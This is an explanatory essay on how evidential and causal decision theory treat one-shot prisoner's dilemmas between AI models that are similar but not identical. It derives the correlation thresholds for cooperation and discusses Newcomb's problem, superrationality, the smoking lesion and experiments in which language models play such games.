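# Evidential decision theory and cooperation between AI models that are similar but not identical

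## The prisoner's dilemma, two theories of choice, and the case of an exact copy

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a philosophical theory of rational choice. It holds that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, counting both what the act causes and what it indicates about the world. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), holds that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects and give no weight to what the act merely indicates. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes an agent following CDT as trying to improve the world it is in, and one following EDT as trying to give itself good news about that world. The two theories agree in most everyday choices, since an act is usually good news because of what it causes. They disagree when a choice is evidence about something the agent cannot affect. The standard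 example is the choice of another agent who thinks in much the same way.

That example used to be exotic, because no person has an exact duplicate. But as *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out, people copy software all the time, so an AI agent may well face a copy or near-copy of itself, for instance when two users each send out an instance of the same program to act for them. In other cases the agent will face a different model that shares some of its training data and habits of reasoning. EDT has a simple answer for an exact copy, but for a different model its answer depends on how much one agent's choice reveals about the other's, which is much harder to know.

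### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, once, without communicating and without knowing what the other has chosen. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had language models (the text-producing programs behind most current AI agents) play it for these payoffs, in points:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
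|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 each | 0 for the player, 3 for the other |
| **Player defects** | 3 for the player, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Each player wants only to maximise its own points. (A player that also valued the other's points would be in a different game, with different numbers in the cells.)

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. It is one point better either way, so game theorists call it the dominant act. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 each from mutual cooperation. The threat of retaliation can keep players cooperating when they meet repeatedly, but there is no such threat in a single round.

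Dominance reasoning isn't always safe, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he shouldn't study. His reasoning fails because studying changes his chance of passing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players are out of contact, so neither choice can change the other. One choice can still be evidence about the other, and EDT and CDT disagree about whether this evidential dependence should count.

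### The two calculations

Both theories score an act by averaging the payoffs of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They use different probabilities. Take an act $A$ and the possible states of the world $S_1, S_2, \dots$, which here are just "the other player cooperates" and "the other player defects". EDT weights each state by its probability conditional on the act:

$$V(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\, u(A, S_i)$$

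where $u$ is the payoff. CDT comes in several versions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as equivalent in their recommendations so long as a case meets their background assumptions. The version by the philosopher David Lewis is the easiest to use here:

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(K_i)\, u(A, K_i)$$

Each $K_i$ is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. When a player cannot causally affect the other player, the only two hypotheses that matter are that the other cooperates regardless and that the other defects regardless. The player assigns each the same probability whichever act it is considering.

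Now let the other player be an exact copy, certain to choose the same act. Philosophers call this the twin prisoner's dilemma. Conditional on cooperating, the copy cooperates with probability 1, and conditional on defecting, it defects with probability 1. So EDT gives

$$V(\text{cooperate}) = 1 \times 2 + 0 \times 0 = 2, \qquad V(\text{defect}) = 0 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 1$$

and recommends cooperating. For CDT, let $p$ be the probability that the copy cooperates, whatever the player thinks that is. Then

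$$U(\text{cooperate}) = 2p, \qquad U(\text{defect}) = 3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$$

and defecting wins by exactly one point for every value of $p$. The causal reasoner can be fully aware of the likeness. Having settled on defecting, it can infer that its copy will defect too, and expect a payoff of 1. It just doesn't see a reason to cooperate in that, because against a defecting copy cooperation would have earned nothing.

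### Newcomb's problem and the quarrel

The dispute began with a puzzle that Nozick (1969) published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding \$1,000 and an opaque box holding either \$1 million or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. CDT recommends taking both, because doing so yields \$1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there.

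Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per player. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand alone. Each prisoner can therefore take a thousand and may also receive a million, but nothing the prisoner does now can affect whether the million comes. The same is true in Newcomb's problem, except that the million depends on a prediction instead of the other prisoner's choice.

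Lewis then whittles that difference away. The prediction needn't come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, since it is enough that the million depends on some process that *could* have grounded one. The best process of that kind is simulation: build a replica of the agent, put it in the same predicament and see what it does. And the replica closest to hand is another person in the same predicament, which is to say the other prisoner. (Philosophers still argue over whether the two problems are strictly identical, partly because a prisoner faces someone who is also choosing strategically. The overlap is enough for the arguments on each side to carry over.)

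Defenders of CDT think evidential reasoners confuse signs of a good outcome with ways of bringing it about. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a paper first published in 1981, criticises EDT as "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters beyond the agent's control. Lewis would defect however alike the two prisoners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike, because neither prisoner's choice affects the other's and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

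Evidentialists reply that the causal calculation relies on outcomes that can't happen. Two exact copies always make the same choice, so the player can never earn the 3 that comes from defecting while the copy cooperates. Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) defends the general position that attending to what decisions reveal, instead of what they cause, makes for better decisions. Causal theorists have an answer to the objection about impossible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is certain to be right, an agent who took one box would have done better by taking both.

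Agents who follow evidential decision theory also tend to end up with more in these cases. Agents who take one box mostly get the million, while those who take both mostly don't, and copies that cooperate get 2, while copies that defect get 1. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies for those who take both boxes that they never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational. But he concedes that the evidentialist can consistently reject this reply, and concludes that "it's a standoff". A causal reasoner can grant that, before the predictor looks, it would be rational to *cultivate a disposition* to take one box, while holding that taking one box is still a mistake.

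Philosophers remain split. In a 2020 survey, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one. The crux is a disagreement about what a reason for acting is, and better measurements of similarity won't settle it. As Kundu and colleagues observe, someone who reads similarity as mere correlation and follows CDT will defect at every level of it. How alike two models are matters only to an agent that gives evidential reasoning at least some weight. (Functional decision theory, a later rival on which an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, agrees with EDT about exact copies.)

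### Superrationality

The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter reached the same verdict as evidential decision theory without using either theory's formula. In a 1983 magazine column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he argued that if reasoning determines the answer to a symmetric problem, it determines the same answer for everyone, just as two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and every player prefers that everyone cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and take into account that the others do too.

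He tried it on twenty friends. Each sent in one choice, which counted against all nineteen others. Mutual cooperation paid each player \$3 and mutual defection paid each \$1. When the choices differed, the defector got \$5 and the cooperator got nothing. Hofstadter expected a majority to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got \$43 and each cooperator \$15. Some of the cooperators hadn't followed the argument either. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector.

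The most instructive answer came from Scott Buresh, who defected even though he assumed that the others thought as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he inferred that about a third of the group would cooperate, and then worked out his best reply to that number. The best reply to any fixed number of cooperators is to defect. He had used his own inclinations as evidence about the others, but he treated their choices as independent of his final decision. For his belief in their similarity to lead him to cooperate, he would also have had to treat that decision as evidence of what they would choose.

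Hofstadter acknowledges the argument's weak point, calling the claim that everyone else will do the same "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal". The claim assumes that reason compels one particular answer, which is what the two decision theories dispute. Lewis and Hofstadter were both careful reasoners, and they would have sent in different letters. The claim also assumes that the other players follow reason where it leads, but the twenty replies suggest that many people don't, or that they reach different answers. Lewis notes that two prisoners may instead be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. That would serve an evidential reasoner equally well, because the evidential argument depends on a fact about the particular pair of players.

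### What makes two AI agents copies

For AI agents, we can at least list what would have to be the same for two of them to be exact copies. Kundu and colleagues list the underlying model, its quantization, the orchestration of the agent and the instructions in its prompt. The underlying model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Quantization rounds those numbers to save memory, so two companies can serve the same model in slightly different forms. Orchestration is the software around the model: its tools, its memory and the number of times it can think before acting. The prompt is the text the model receives, including any goals the user has set.

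Even exact copies of a language model, which share the same tendencies, can give different answers to the same question, because a model normally samples each piece of its output at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Kundu and colleagues ran their models at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

How much does this matter? Suppose two copies each cooperate with the same probability $q$ and draw independently. Each expects

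$$2q^2 + 3q(1-q) + (1-q)^2 = 1 + q$$

points, which is highest at $q = 1$. Hofstadter did the same sum for his own payoffs and also found certain cooperation best. So if the copies' reasoning settles the matter firmly, sampling hardly gets in the way. If it leaves them torn, at $q = 0.5$ say, they match only half the time, no better than two strangers flipping coins.

Below the exact copy there is a long slope. Kundu and colleagues mention agents that share a design, agents with the same model at their core, and agents that behave alike only because their models learned from overlapping data. They also point to earlier findings that models from different companies resemble one another in their errors and in the attacks that work on them. A rough ordering would be:

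| The two agents | What can pull their choices apart |
|---|---|
| Same weights, prompt and tools, no random sampling | Nothing, given identical inputs |
| The same, with random sampling | Chance, where the model is undecided |
| Same weights, different prompt, tools or role | Different goals, instructions or information |
| Same original weights, but different quantization or further training | Rounding (usually a small change) or new habits (possibly a large one) |
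| Different models from one company | Size, version and later stages of training |
| Models from different companies | Most of the design and training, apart from overlapping data and common methods |
| Systems with no common design or data | Everything except the problem itself |

The ordering is only rough because the table ranks whole systems, while only one decision matters in the game. In this game, a copy prompted to be generous to strangers could easily be further from the original than a competitor's model with the original prompt.

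In the top row, EDT clearly recommends cooperating. If the two choices are independent, as they may well be in the bottom row, $P(S_i \mid A)$ is the same for both acts, so the evidential formula gives the same numbers as the causal one and EDT also recommends defecting. Its recommendation must change somewhere between these cases. Lewis thought that even a poor replica could have some predictive power, and with a thousand dollars set against a million, EDT favours declining the thousand if the replica matches the agent's choice more than 50.05% of the time. The stakes in the matrix above are much less lopsided. How far can the likeness weaken at those payoffs before an evidential reasoner should defect?

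## How strong the link between two decisions must be

Let $p$ be the probability that the other player cooperates given that an evidential reasoner cooperates, and let $q$ be the same probability given that the reasoner defects. Against an exact copy, $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, while against a player whose choice is independent of the reasoner's, $p$ and $q$ are equal. A different AI model will usually fall in between, so we need to know how far apart $p$ and $q$ must be for cooperation to be the better choice.

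### The condition for cooperating

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. Each player gets $R$ (the reward) when both cooperate and $P$ (the punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets $T$ (the temptation) and the cooperator gets $S$ (the sucker's payoff). In a prisoner's dilemma $T > R > P > S$. The evidential comparison, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out in the same form, is between

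$$V(\text{cooperate}) = pR + (1-p)S \qquad \text{and} \qquad V(\text{defect}) = qT + (1-q)P$$

In the standard matrix, where the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q$. Cooperating is better when $2p > 1 + 2q$, which is to say when

$$p - q > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Call this difference $\Delta$, the decision correlation. It measures how much the reasoner's cooperating, as opposed to defecting, raises the probability that the other player cooperates. (It isn't quite the correlation coefficient of statistics, although the two are equal when both players are equally likely to cooperate overall.)

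The threshold is one half because defecting gains the reasoner one point for certain, while the other player's cooperation is worth two points to it. Cooperating must therefore raise the probability of the other player's cooperation by at least 0.5 to make up for the lost point.

This standard is fairly demanding. Suppose a model thinks the other player will cooperate with probability 0.7 if the model cooperates and 0.3 if it defects. Cooperating is then worth 1.4 points and defecting 1.6, so EDT recommends defecting even though the link seems substantial. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the two values swap and EDT recommends cooperating.

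None of this changes the decision of a causal reasoner, which uses the same number for $p$ and $q$ and so gets a $\Delta$ of zero however similar the players are.

### Cheap and expensive cooperation

The threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose each player can pay 1 point to give the other player $k$ points, with $k$ greater than 1. Cooperating is then worth $kp - 1$ and defecting is worth $kq$, so EDT recommends cooperating when

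$$\Delta > \frac{1}{k}$$

The standard matrix is this game with $k = 2$ and one point added to every payoff. Adding that point doesn't change the threshold, and neither does multiplying every payoff by the same positive number. Making help more valuable relative to its cost lowers the threshold. Kundu and colleagues also studied versions in which mutual cooperation pays 5 or 10 points while cooperating still costs 1, and the threshold falls to 20% and 10% respectively. A link of $\Delta = 0.15$ would be far too weak in the standard game but strong enough when help is worth ten times its cost.

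The 50.05% that Lewis gives for a thousand dollars set against a million is an instance of the same rule. He takes the probability that the two players decide alike given that the agent cooperates, which is $p$, and the probability that they decide alike given that the agent defects, which is $1 - q$, and averages them:

$$\frac{p + (1 - q)}{2} = \frac{1 + \Delta}{2}$$

With $k = 1000$, $\Delta$ must exceed 0.001, so the average must exceed 0.5005, compared with 0.75 in the standard matrix. Lewis adds in a footnote that a partner may not meet even his low standard, because the players are unlike, because both are apt to choose at random, or because the thousand is worth too much relative to the million. In that case, both theories recommend defecting.

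Evolutionary biologists use much the same arithmetic for organisms that don't make decisions. William Hamilton's theory of kin selection implies that helping a relative can spread when their relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, which is $1/k$ again. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so at the standard payoffs they would be exactly at the threshold. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* connects Hamilton's theory to a model in which individuals are "hardwired" to cooperate or defect and meet each other by some non-random process. The outcome depends on how much more likely a cooperator is than a defector to meet a cooperator. *Cooperation in an Assortative Matching Prisoners Dilemma Experiment with Pro-Social Dummies* writes this difference as $P(C \mid C) - P(C \mid D)$, which has the same form as $\Delta$.

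I don't think the parallel gives EDT much support against CDT. Selection favours whichever type does better on average, but a causal theorist can accept that and still deny that an individual with a real choice should treat that choice as evidence.

### Caring about the other player

So far the reasoner has cared only about its own points. If it also cares somewhat about the other player's points, a weaker link is enough to justify cooperating.

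Suppose the reasoner values each point the other player gets at 0.2 of a point of its own. In the standard matrix, mutual cooperation is then worth 2.4 to the reasoner, mutual defection 1.2, defecting alone 3, and cooperating alone 0.6 (nothing for itself, plus a fifth of the other player's 3). If the other player cooperates with probability $p$ given that the reasoner cooperates, and $q$ given that it defects, then cooperating has an expected value of $0.6 + 1.8p$ and defecting has an expected value of $1.2 + 1.8q$. The reasoner should therefore cooperate when $\Delta = p - q$ exceeds one third, instead of the one half required when it values only its own points.

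More generally, let $K$ be the value it puts on one of the other player's points. As a rule of thumb, concern and correlation simply add up, and the reasoner should cooperate when

$$K + \Delta > \frac{1}{k}$$

The exact condition, $kK + (k - K)\Delta > 1$, is slightly stricter than the rule of thumb, which would have put the threshold for $\Delta$ at 0.3 in the example above. The two differ because a counterpart that cooperates also gives something up, and a reasoner that cares about the counterpart counts that loss too. The correction is small when $K$ and $\Delta$ are both small.

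When $K$ exceeds $1/k$, cooperation requires no link between the decisions. The reasoner values the help more than what it gives up to provide it, so even a causal reasoner with those values would cooperate. Below that level, a little concern can make up for a link that would be too weak on its own. Cooperation between two models therefore isn't by itself evidence that either follows EDT.

### When the difference alone is not enough

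The $1/k$ rule has a hidden assumption, which is that the other player's cooperation is worth the same to the reasoner whether the reasoner cooperates or defects. Many prisoner's dilemmas don't satisfy this. Take another common set of payoffs, 5 for temptation, 3 for reward, 1 for punishment and 0 for the sucker. The other player's cooperation is now worth 3 points to a cooperator but 4 points to a defector. Cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $5q + (1-q)$, so the condition is

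$$3p > 1 + 4q$$

If the other player would never cooperate with a defector ($q = 0$), then $p$ only has to exceed one third. If $q$ is one quarter, $p$ has to exceed two thirds. If $q$ is one half, $p$ would have to exceed 1, so cooperation can never be the better choice.

The same $\Delta$ can therefore support opposite choices. With $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0$, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting is worth 1. With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.3$, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting is worth 2.2. $\Delta$ is 0.4 in both cases, but EDT recommends cooperating in the first case and defecting in the second. A selfish evidential reasoner thus has less reason to cooperate with a counterpart that is generous to everyone, because defecting against it yields a high payoff.

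*What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, a companion document to an online post about superrationality, reaches the same point from another direction. Alice thinks there is some chance that her decision and Bob's are linked, so that he does whatever she does. If they aren't linked, Bob cooperates with a probability $g$ that doesn't depend on her. At the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Alice should cooperate when the chance of a link exceeds

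$$\frac{1 + g}{3 + g}$$

The threshold for the strength of the link is one third if an unlinked Bob would certainly defect and one half if he would certainly cooperate. If the temptation payoff is lowered from 5 to 4, the threshold is one third regardless of what an unlinked Bob would do.

The document credits Johannes Treutlein with suggesting that this happens when payoffs are "additively decomposable", meaning that a player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on its own act and another that depends on the other player's. This requires that $T + S = R + P$. The standard matrix meets this condition, since $3 + 0 = 2 + 1$. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the sums are 5 and 4, so the condition fails and Alice also needs to estimate what Bob would do if he weren't linked to her. The document leaves open how she should do this.

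### What "80% similar" could mean

A model told that the other player is "80% similar" to it can't use that figure unless it is clear what the percentage measures.

The 80% can be read as a match probability, $m$, meaning that whichever act the reasoner chooses, there is an 80% chance that the other player chooses the same one. Then $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, and in the remaining 20% of cases the other player does the *opposite* of what the reasoner does.

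Another reading is that 80% is a similarity value, $b$. There is an 80% chance that the other player's choice follows the reasoner's, and otherwise the other player chooses independently. This is Alice's situation, and Kundu and colleagues build their formal model on the same idea. If the independent choice is to cooperate with probability $g$, then

$$p = b + (1-b)g, \qquad q = (1-b)g, \qquad \Delta = b$$

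Here the remaining 20% of cases have no link in either direction, and the two players may still match by chance. The readings give the following results in the standard matrix.

| What the number means | $p$ | $q$ | $\Delta$ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% match probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 80% similarity value, otherwise defects | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
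| 80% similarity value, otherwise cooperates half the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 60% match probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 60% similarity value, otherwise defects | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A reported score could be either the probability $m$ that the two decisions match or the similarity value $\Delta = 2m - 1$. An evidential reasoner should cooperate if $m$ exceeds three quarters, which is equivalent to $\Delta$ exceeding one half. If the score is between 50% and 75%, such as 60%, the reasoner should therefore cooperate if it is a similarity value and defect if it is a match probability. At 80%, the reasoner should cooperate on either reading, and only the margin differs.

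Match probability and similarity value express the same threshold on different scales. A similarity value of 50% gives an average match probability of 75%, because an unlinked player matches half the time when we average over the reasoner's two acts. At the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the match probability must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. The similarity value must exceed a threshold between 33% and 50%, depending on what an unlinked player would do.

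It's easy to write a similarity score that can be read in more than one way. Kundu and colleagues dropped their first wording, which said only that the model was some percentage similar to its opponent, after finding at least three incompatible interpretations of it in the models' reasoning.

The calculation is the same whether a reasoner is 80% confident that the two decisions are perfectly linked or certain that they are partly linked, with a strength of 0.8. Both cases give the same $p$ and $q$, and EDT uses nothing else about the other player. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* treats a link on a single decision as all or nothing, but notes that uncertainty about such a link is mathematically equivalent to belief in a partial one.

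### The same threshold for human players

Psychologists have a version of the match threshold for people. The psychologist Ilan Fischer developed a theory called subjective expected relative similarity, on which people estimate how likely a stranger is to make the same choice as they do, and cooperate if that probability is high enough for the game at hand:

$$m > \frac{T - S}{(T - S) + (R - P)}$$

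For the standard matrix this gives $3/(3+1)$, or three quarters. In any prisoner's dilemma the threshold lies between one half and 1. It is close to one half when two conditions both hold: defecting alone has a payoff only slightly higher than mutual cooperation, and mutual defection has a payoff only slightly higher than cooperating alone. It is close to 1 when mutual cooperation is barely better than mutual defection.

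In *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, Fischer and Savranevski (2023) tested the theory on 504 university students, each of whom played a single game for money. Before playing, pairs of students sat side by side and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or from coin tosses. They were shown each other's answers to the last six, which gave each student some idea of how the other thought. The students then went to separate cubicles to play a prisoner's dilemma or one of two other games. After choosing, but before learning the result, they rated how closely the other person's thought processes resembled their own.

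In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 20, 16, 4 and 1, which give a threshold of 0.61, and 73.6% of players cooperated. In the other, mutual defection paid 12 instead of 4, which raises the threshold to 0.83, and 43.5% cooperated. Among players who rated their similarity to the other person in the upper half of the scale, 64.5% cooperated, compared with 46.8% of those who rated it in the lower half.

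Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, but I think they are fairly weak evidence that people reason this way. Raising the payoff for mutual defection also increases what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, so many other theories would predict less cooperation. And since the students gave their ratings after choosing, some who had already decided to cooperate may have judged the other person more similar to justify it. The researchers didn't manipulate perceived similarity, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. More cooperation between similar people wouldn't show evidential reasoning either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real twins cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas more often than strangers do, without suggesting that they follow the argument about replicas.

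### Agreement without dependence

Fischer's rule uses the same probability that the players match whether the reasoner cooperates or defects. This is safe only if that probability is about the same in both cases. Otherwise, an agreement rate can be very misleading.

Two models that each cooperate 95% of the time, independently of each other, both cooperate in 90.25% of games and both defect in 0.25%, so they agree about 90% of the time. Each model cooperates with probability 0.95 whether the other cooperates or defects, so $p$ and $q$ are both 0.95 and $\Delta$ is zero. Cooperating is worth 1.9 points and defecting 2.9, so an evidential reasoner that knows these numbers should defect. Someone who put the 90% agreement rate into the match formula would wrongly conclude that each should cooperate, because 90% is well above three quarters.

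If I defect, the chance that the other player does the same is only 5%, so it is a mistake to use the overall 90% rate of agreement for that case. Defections are too rare to affect the overall rate much, but an agent using EDT has to consider what follows from defecting as carefully as what follows from cooperating. Lewis's average avoids this problem because it gives the two acts equal weight, however rarely the agent performs one of them. Here it is $(0.95 + 0.05)/2$, or one half, as expected for two players whose decisions are not linked.

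The agreement rate can also make the link look weaker than it is. Suppose the reasoner cooperates 95% of the time, and the other player cooperates with probability 0.6 when the reasoner cooperates and never when the reasoner defects. They agree in only 62% of games, but $\Delta$ is 0.6, which is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating in the standard matrix.

What the reasoner already knows also matters. Suppose the reasoner in the earlier example, where two models agree about 90% of the time, doesn't know whether models like these cooperate 95% or 5% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. The models still choose independently once the rate is fixed, but the reasoner's own choice is now good evidence about the rate. If the reasoner cooperates, the rate is probably 95%. The probabilities are then $p = 0.905$ and $q = 0.095$, so $\Delta$ is 0.81. The agreement rate hasn't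 changed, but EDT now recommends cooperating.

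## Why different models might decide alike, and what can remove the evidence

Two models that choose independently can still be strongly linked if they have the same tendency and the reasoner doesn't know what it is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways different models can come to share a tendency. One is a shared creation process, as with two AI systems built on the same base model (the general-purpose model that a developer trains first and adapts later), or two organisms that share genes. The other is a convergent solution, where agents independently work out similar strategies because they face similar problems.

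### Shared origins and shared reasoning

Two models with different weights can still have a shared origin. Different developers train on much of the same public text. Some also use distillation, training one model to imitate another's outputs, which can pass on habits even to a model with a different design. Either way, the models can come to share leanings without reasoning their way to them, such as a preference for whichever option sounds friendlier.

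*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested pairs of copies of the same model in games where they had no signal to coordinate on. The copies tended to choose the same focal action, the one that stands out. This helped in games that reward matching but hurt when the players needed to do different things, because two copies reasoning identically had no way to decide who should do which. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did well in nearly every type of game with two available actions, but in only one type with three. Larger models were no better at this, which the paper interprets as a sign that the ability comes from training data or later training to follow instructions.

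Hofstadter's two schoolchildren, who are given the same division problem, are an example of a convergent solution. They agree because the problem has one answer and both can find it. The equivalent for two models is reasoning convergence, where both base their decisions on the same considerations, so their conclusions agree whichever act those considerations favor. This requires more than choosing the same act. Suppose one model cooperates because its user told it to be generous, and another because it accepts the evidential argument. Both cooperate, but the first would have done so even if the evidential argument had failed.

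Shared weights and convergent reasoning survive different changes. A new prompt doesn't change the weights, so common leanings remain, although an explicit instruction can override them. Convergent reasoning should survive a rewording if the payoffs and goals stay the same. A new role is more likely to weaken the evidence, especially if it changes the models' goals. If one model is a buyer's agent and the other a seller's, but each still wants only its own points in a symmetric game, both can follow the same argument. If the roles give them different goals, they are no longer solving the same problem, and even identical weights may not be strong evidence that they will decide alike.

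Models from different developers don't share weights, but they can still be similar because of overlapping training data or distillation, and their reasoning can converge regardless of who developed them. Kundu and colleagues note that different companies' models also resemble each other in their strategic decisions. They cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other player to reason as they did, rather than on whether it was the same model.

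In practice the two kinds of link overlap. Models trained on the same textbooks have learned the same arguments, so it can be hard to tell whether they agree because an argument is good or because both were trained on it. The difference matters to an evidential reasoner only because it affects what could later remove the evidence.

### The smoking lesion

A causal decision theorist would object that shared training is a common cause of both decisions, and that a model can't change its past training by cooperating now. The standard illustration of this objection is a medical example called the smoking lesion.

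In a hypothetical world, smoking is harmless, but half of all people have a lesion that causes a fatal disease. The lesion also causes a craving for cigarettes, which 90% of people with the lesion have, compared with 10% of people without it. Of those with the craving, 90% smoke, as do 10% of those without it. So 82% of smokers have the lesion, against 18% of non-smokers.

CDT recommends smoking to someone who would enjoy it, since smoking does no harm. EDT appears to recommend abstaining, because smoking seems to be evidence of having the lesion. Most people find that advice absurd, because abstaining doesn't remove a lesion. The causal theorist argues that cooperating with a similar model is the same mistake. In this argument, training plays the role of the lesion, and a model that cooperates is like a person who gives up cigarettes in the hope of not having the lesion.

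Evidentialists can accept this description of how the link arises, and Meulemans and colleagues build it into their theory of repeated games. In that theory, an agent considers many hypotheses about the world, each of which specifies how the agent and the other players behave. Within any one hypothesis, the players' simultaneous choices are independent. The link appears only because the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true and treats its own action as evidence about that. A causal reasoner in the same framework updates only on what it observes, not on its own actions.

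The objection also applies to exact copies, since copying is a common cause too, so it isn't specific to cooperation between different models. Someone who finds it decisive should defect against a twin, as Lewis would. But evidentialists need to explain why a common cause is a reason to cooperate but not a reason to give up smoking.

### The tickle defence

Their best-known answer is the tickle defence. The lesion affects people's choices through a craving, which they can usually feel (the "tickle"). In the numbers above, 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Among people without the craving, the figure is 10%, again whether or not they smoke. Once a person knows whether they have the craving, smoking gives no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking after all.

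Philosophers say that the craving *screens off* the lesion from the choice. More generally, a known fact screens off the evidence in a choice when, given that fact, making the choice wouldn't change any of the relevant probabilities.

The defence depends on self-knowledge. Suppose the lesion instead changed how much people value smoking, and they couldn't tell how much they valued it until they reached for a cigarette. They would then have no tickle to notice in advance, and EDT would still recommend abstaining. Some evidentialists accept this, arguing that any theory can give odd-looking advice to someone who is missing a crucial fact. Others doubt that ignorance of one's own desires could be a reason not to satisfy them.

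A second difficulty, more important here, is that if knowing one's inclinations removes the evidence in the smoking case, it might do the same in the prisoner's dilemma. A model that knows how it is inclined to choose may have no reason to treat its choice as evidence about another model's choice. The tickle defence would then stop EDT from giving absurd medical advice, but it would also lead EDT to recommend defection.

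### What a model knows before it decides

How much evidence a given piece of self-knowledge removes depends on how much uncertainty it leaves. Suppose two models cooperate with the same probability $\theta$, and choose independently once $\theta$ is fixed. The reasoner is unsure what $\theta$ is, and its average estimate is $\mu$. Some algebra on the two conditional probabilities gives

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

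The denominator is the reasoner's total uncertainty about its own act, measured as a variance. The numerator is the part of this uncertainty that comes from not knowing the common tendency. So $\Delta$ is the fraction of the reasoner's uncertainty about its own act that it shares with the other model.

Learning what tendency their training produced removes the evidential link between the two models' choices. A model that has read a reliable evaluation reporting that models like these cooperate 95% of the time knows $\theta$, so the variance is zero and $\Delta$ is zero. Learning only that the two models trained on the same data leaves the link in place, since the shared data is the reason for thinking they have a common tendency at all.

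Earlier games can have nearly the same effect. In the earlier example, the rate is either 95% or 5%, the reasoner considers these equally likely, and $\Delta$ is 0.81. If the reasoner learns that it cooperated in one previous game of the same kind, it becomes 95% confident in the higher rate. Its next choice is then weaker evidence about the rate, and $\Delta$ falls to 0.45, which is below the threshold of one half for the standard matrix.

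The same numbers apply to a reasoner partway through an argument. Suppose the considerations will turn out to favour either cooperating or defecting, and each model follows them correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. A 95% cooperation rate now corresponds to the considerations favouring cooperation. As the reasoner becomes surer how the argument will come out, $\Delta$ declines exactly as before, falling below one half at about 94% confidence.

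| What the reasoner has to go on | Confidence in the 95% rate | $\Delta$ | EDT in the standard matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the two models have the same rate | 50% | 0.81 | Cooperate |
| Partial reasoning that leans towards cooperating | 90% | 0.61 | Cooperate |
| One earlier game, in which it cooperated | 95% | 0.45 | Defect |
| Two earlier games, in which it cooperated both times | 99.7% | 0.04 | Defect |
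| A reliable evaluation that gives the rate | 100% | 0 | Defect |

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that EDT will make AI models cooperate, because better evidence that models like these cooperate gives an evidential reasoner less reason to cooperate. A larger benefit from cooperation helps only up to a point. If the benefit is ten times what a player gives up by cooperating, the threshold is 0.1, so the reasoner would still cooperate after one earlier game but not after two.

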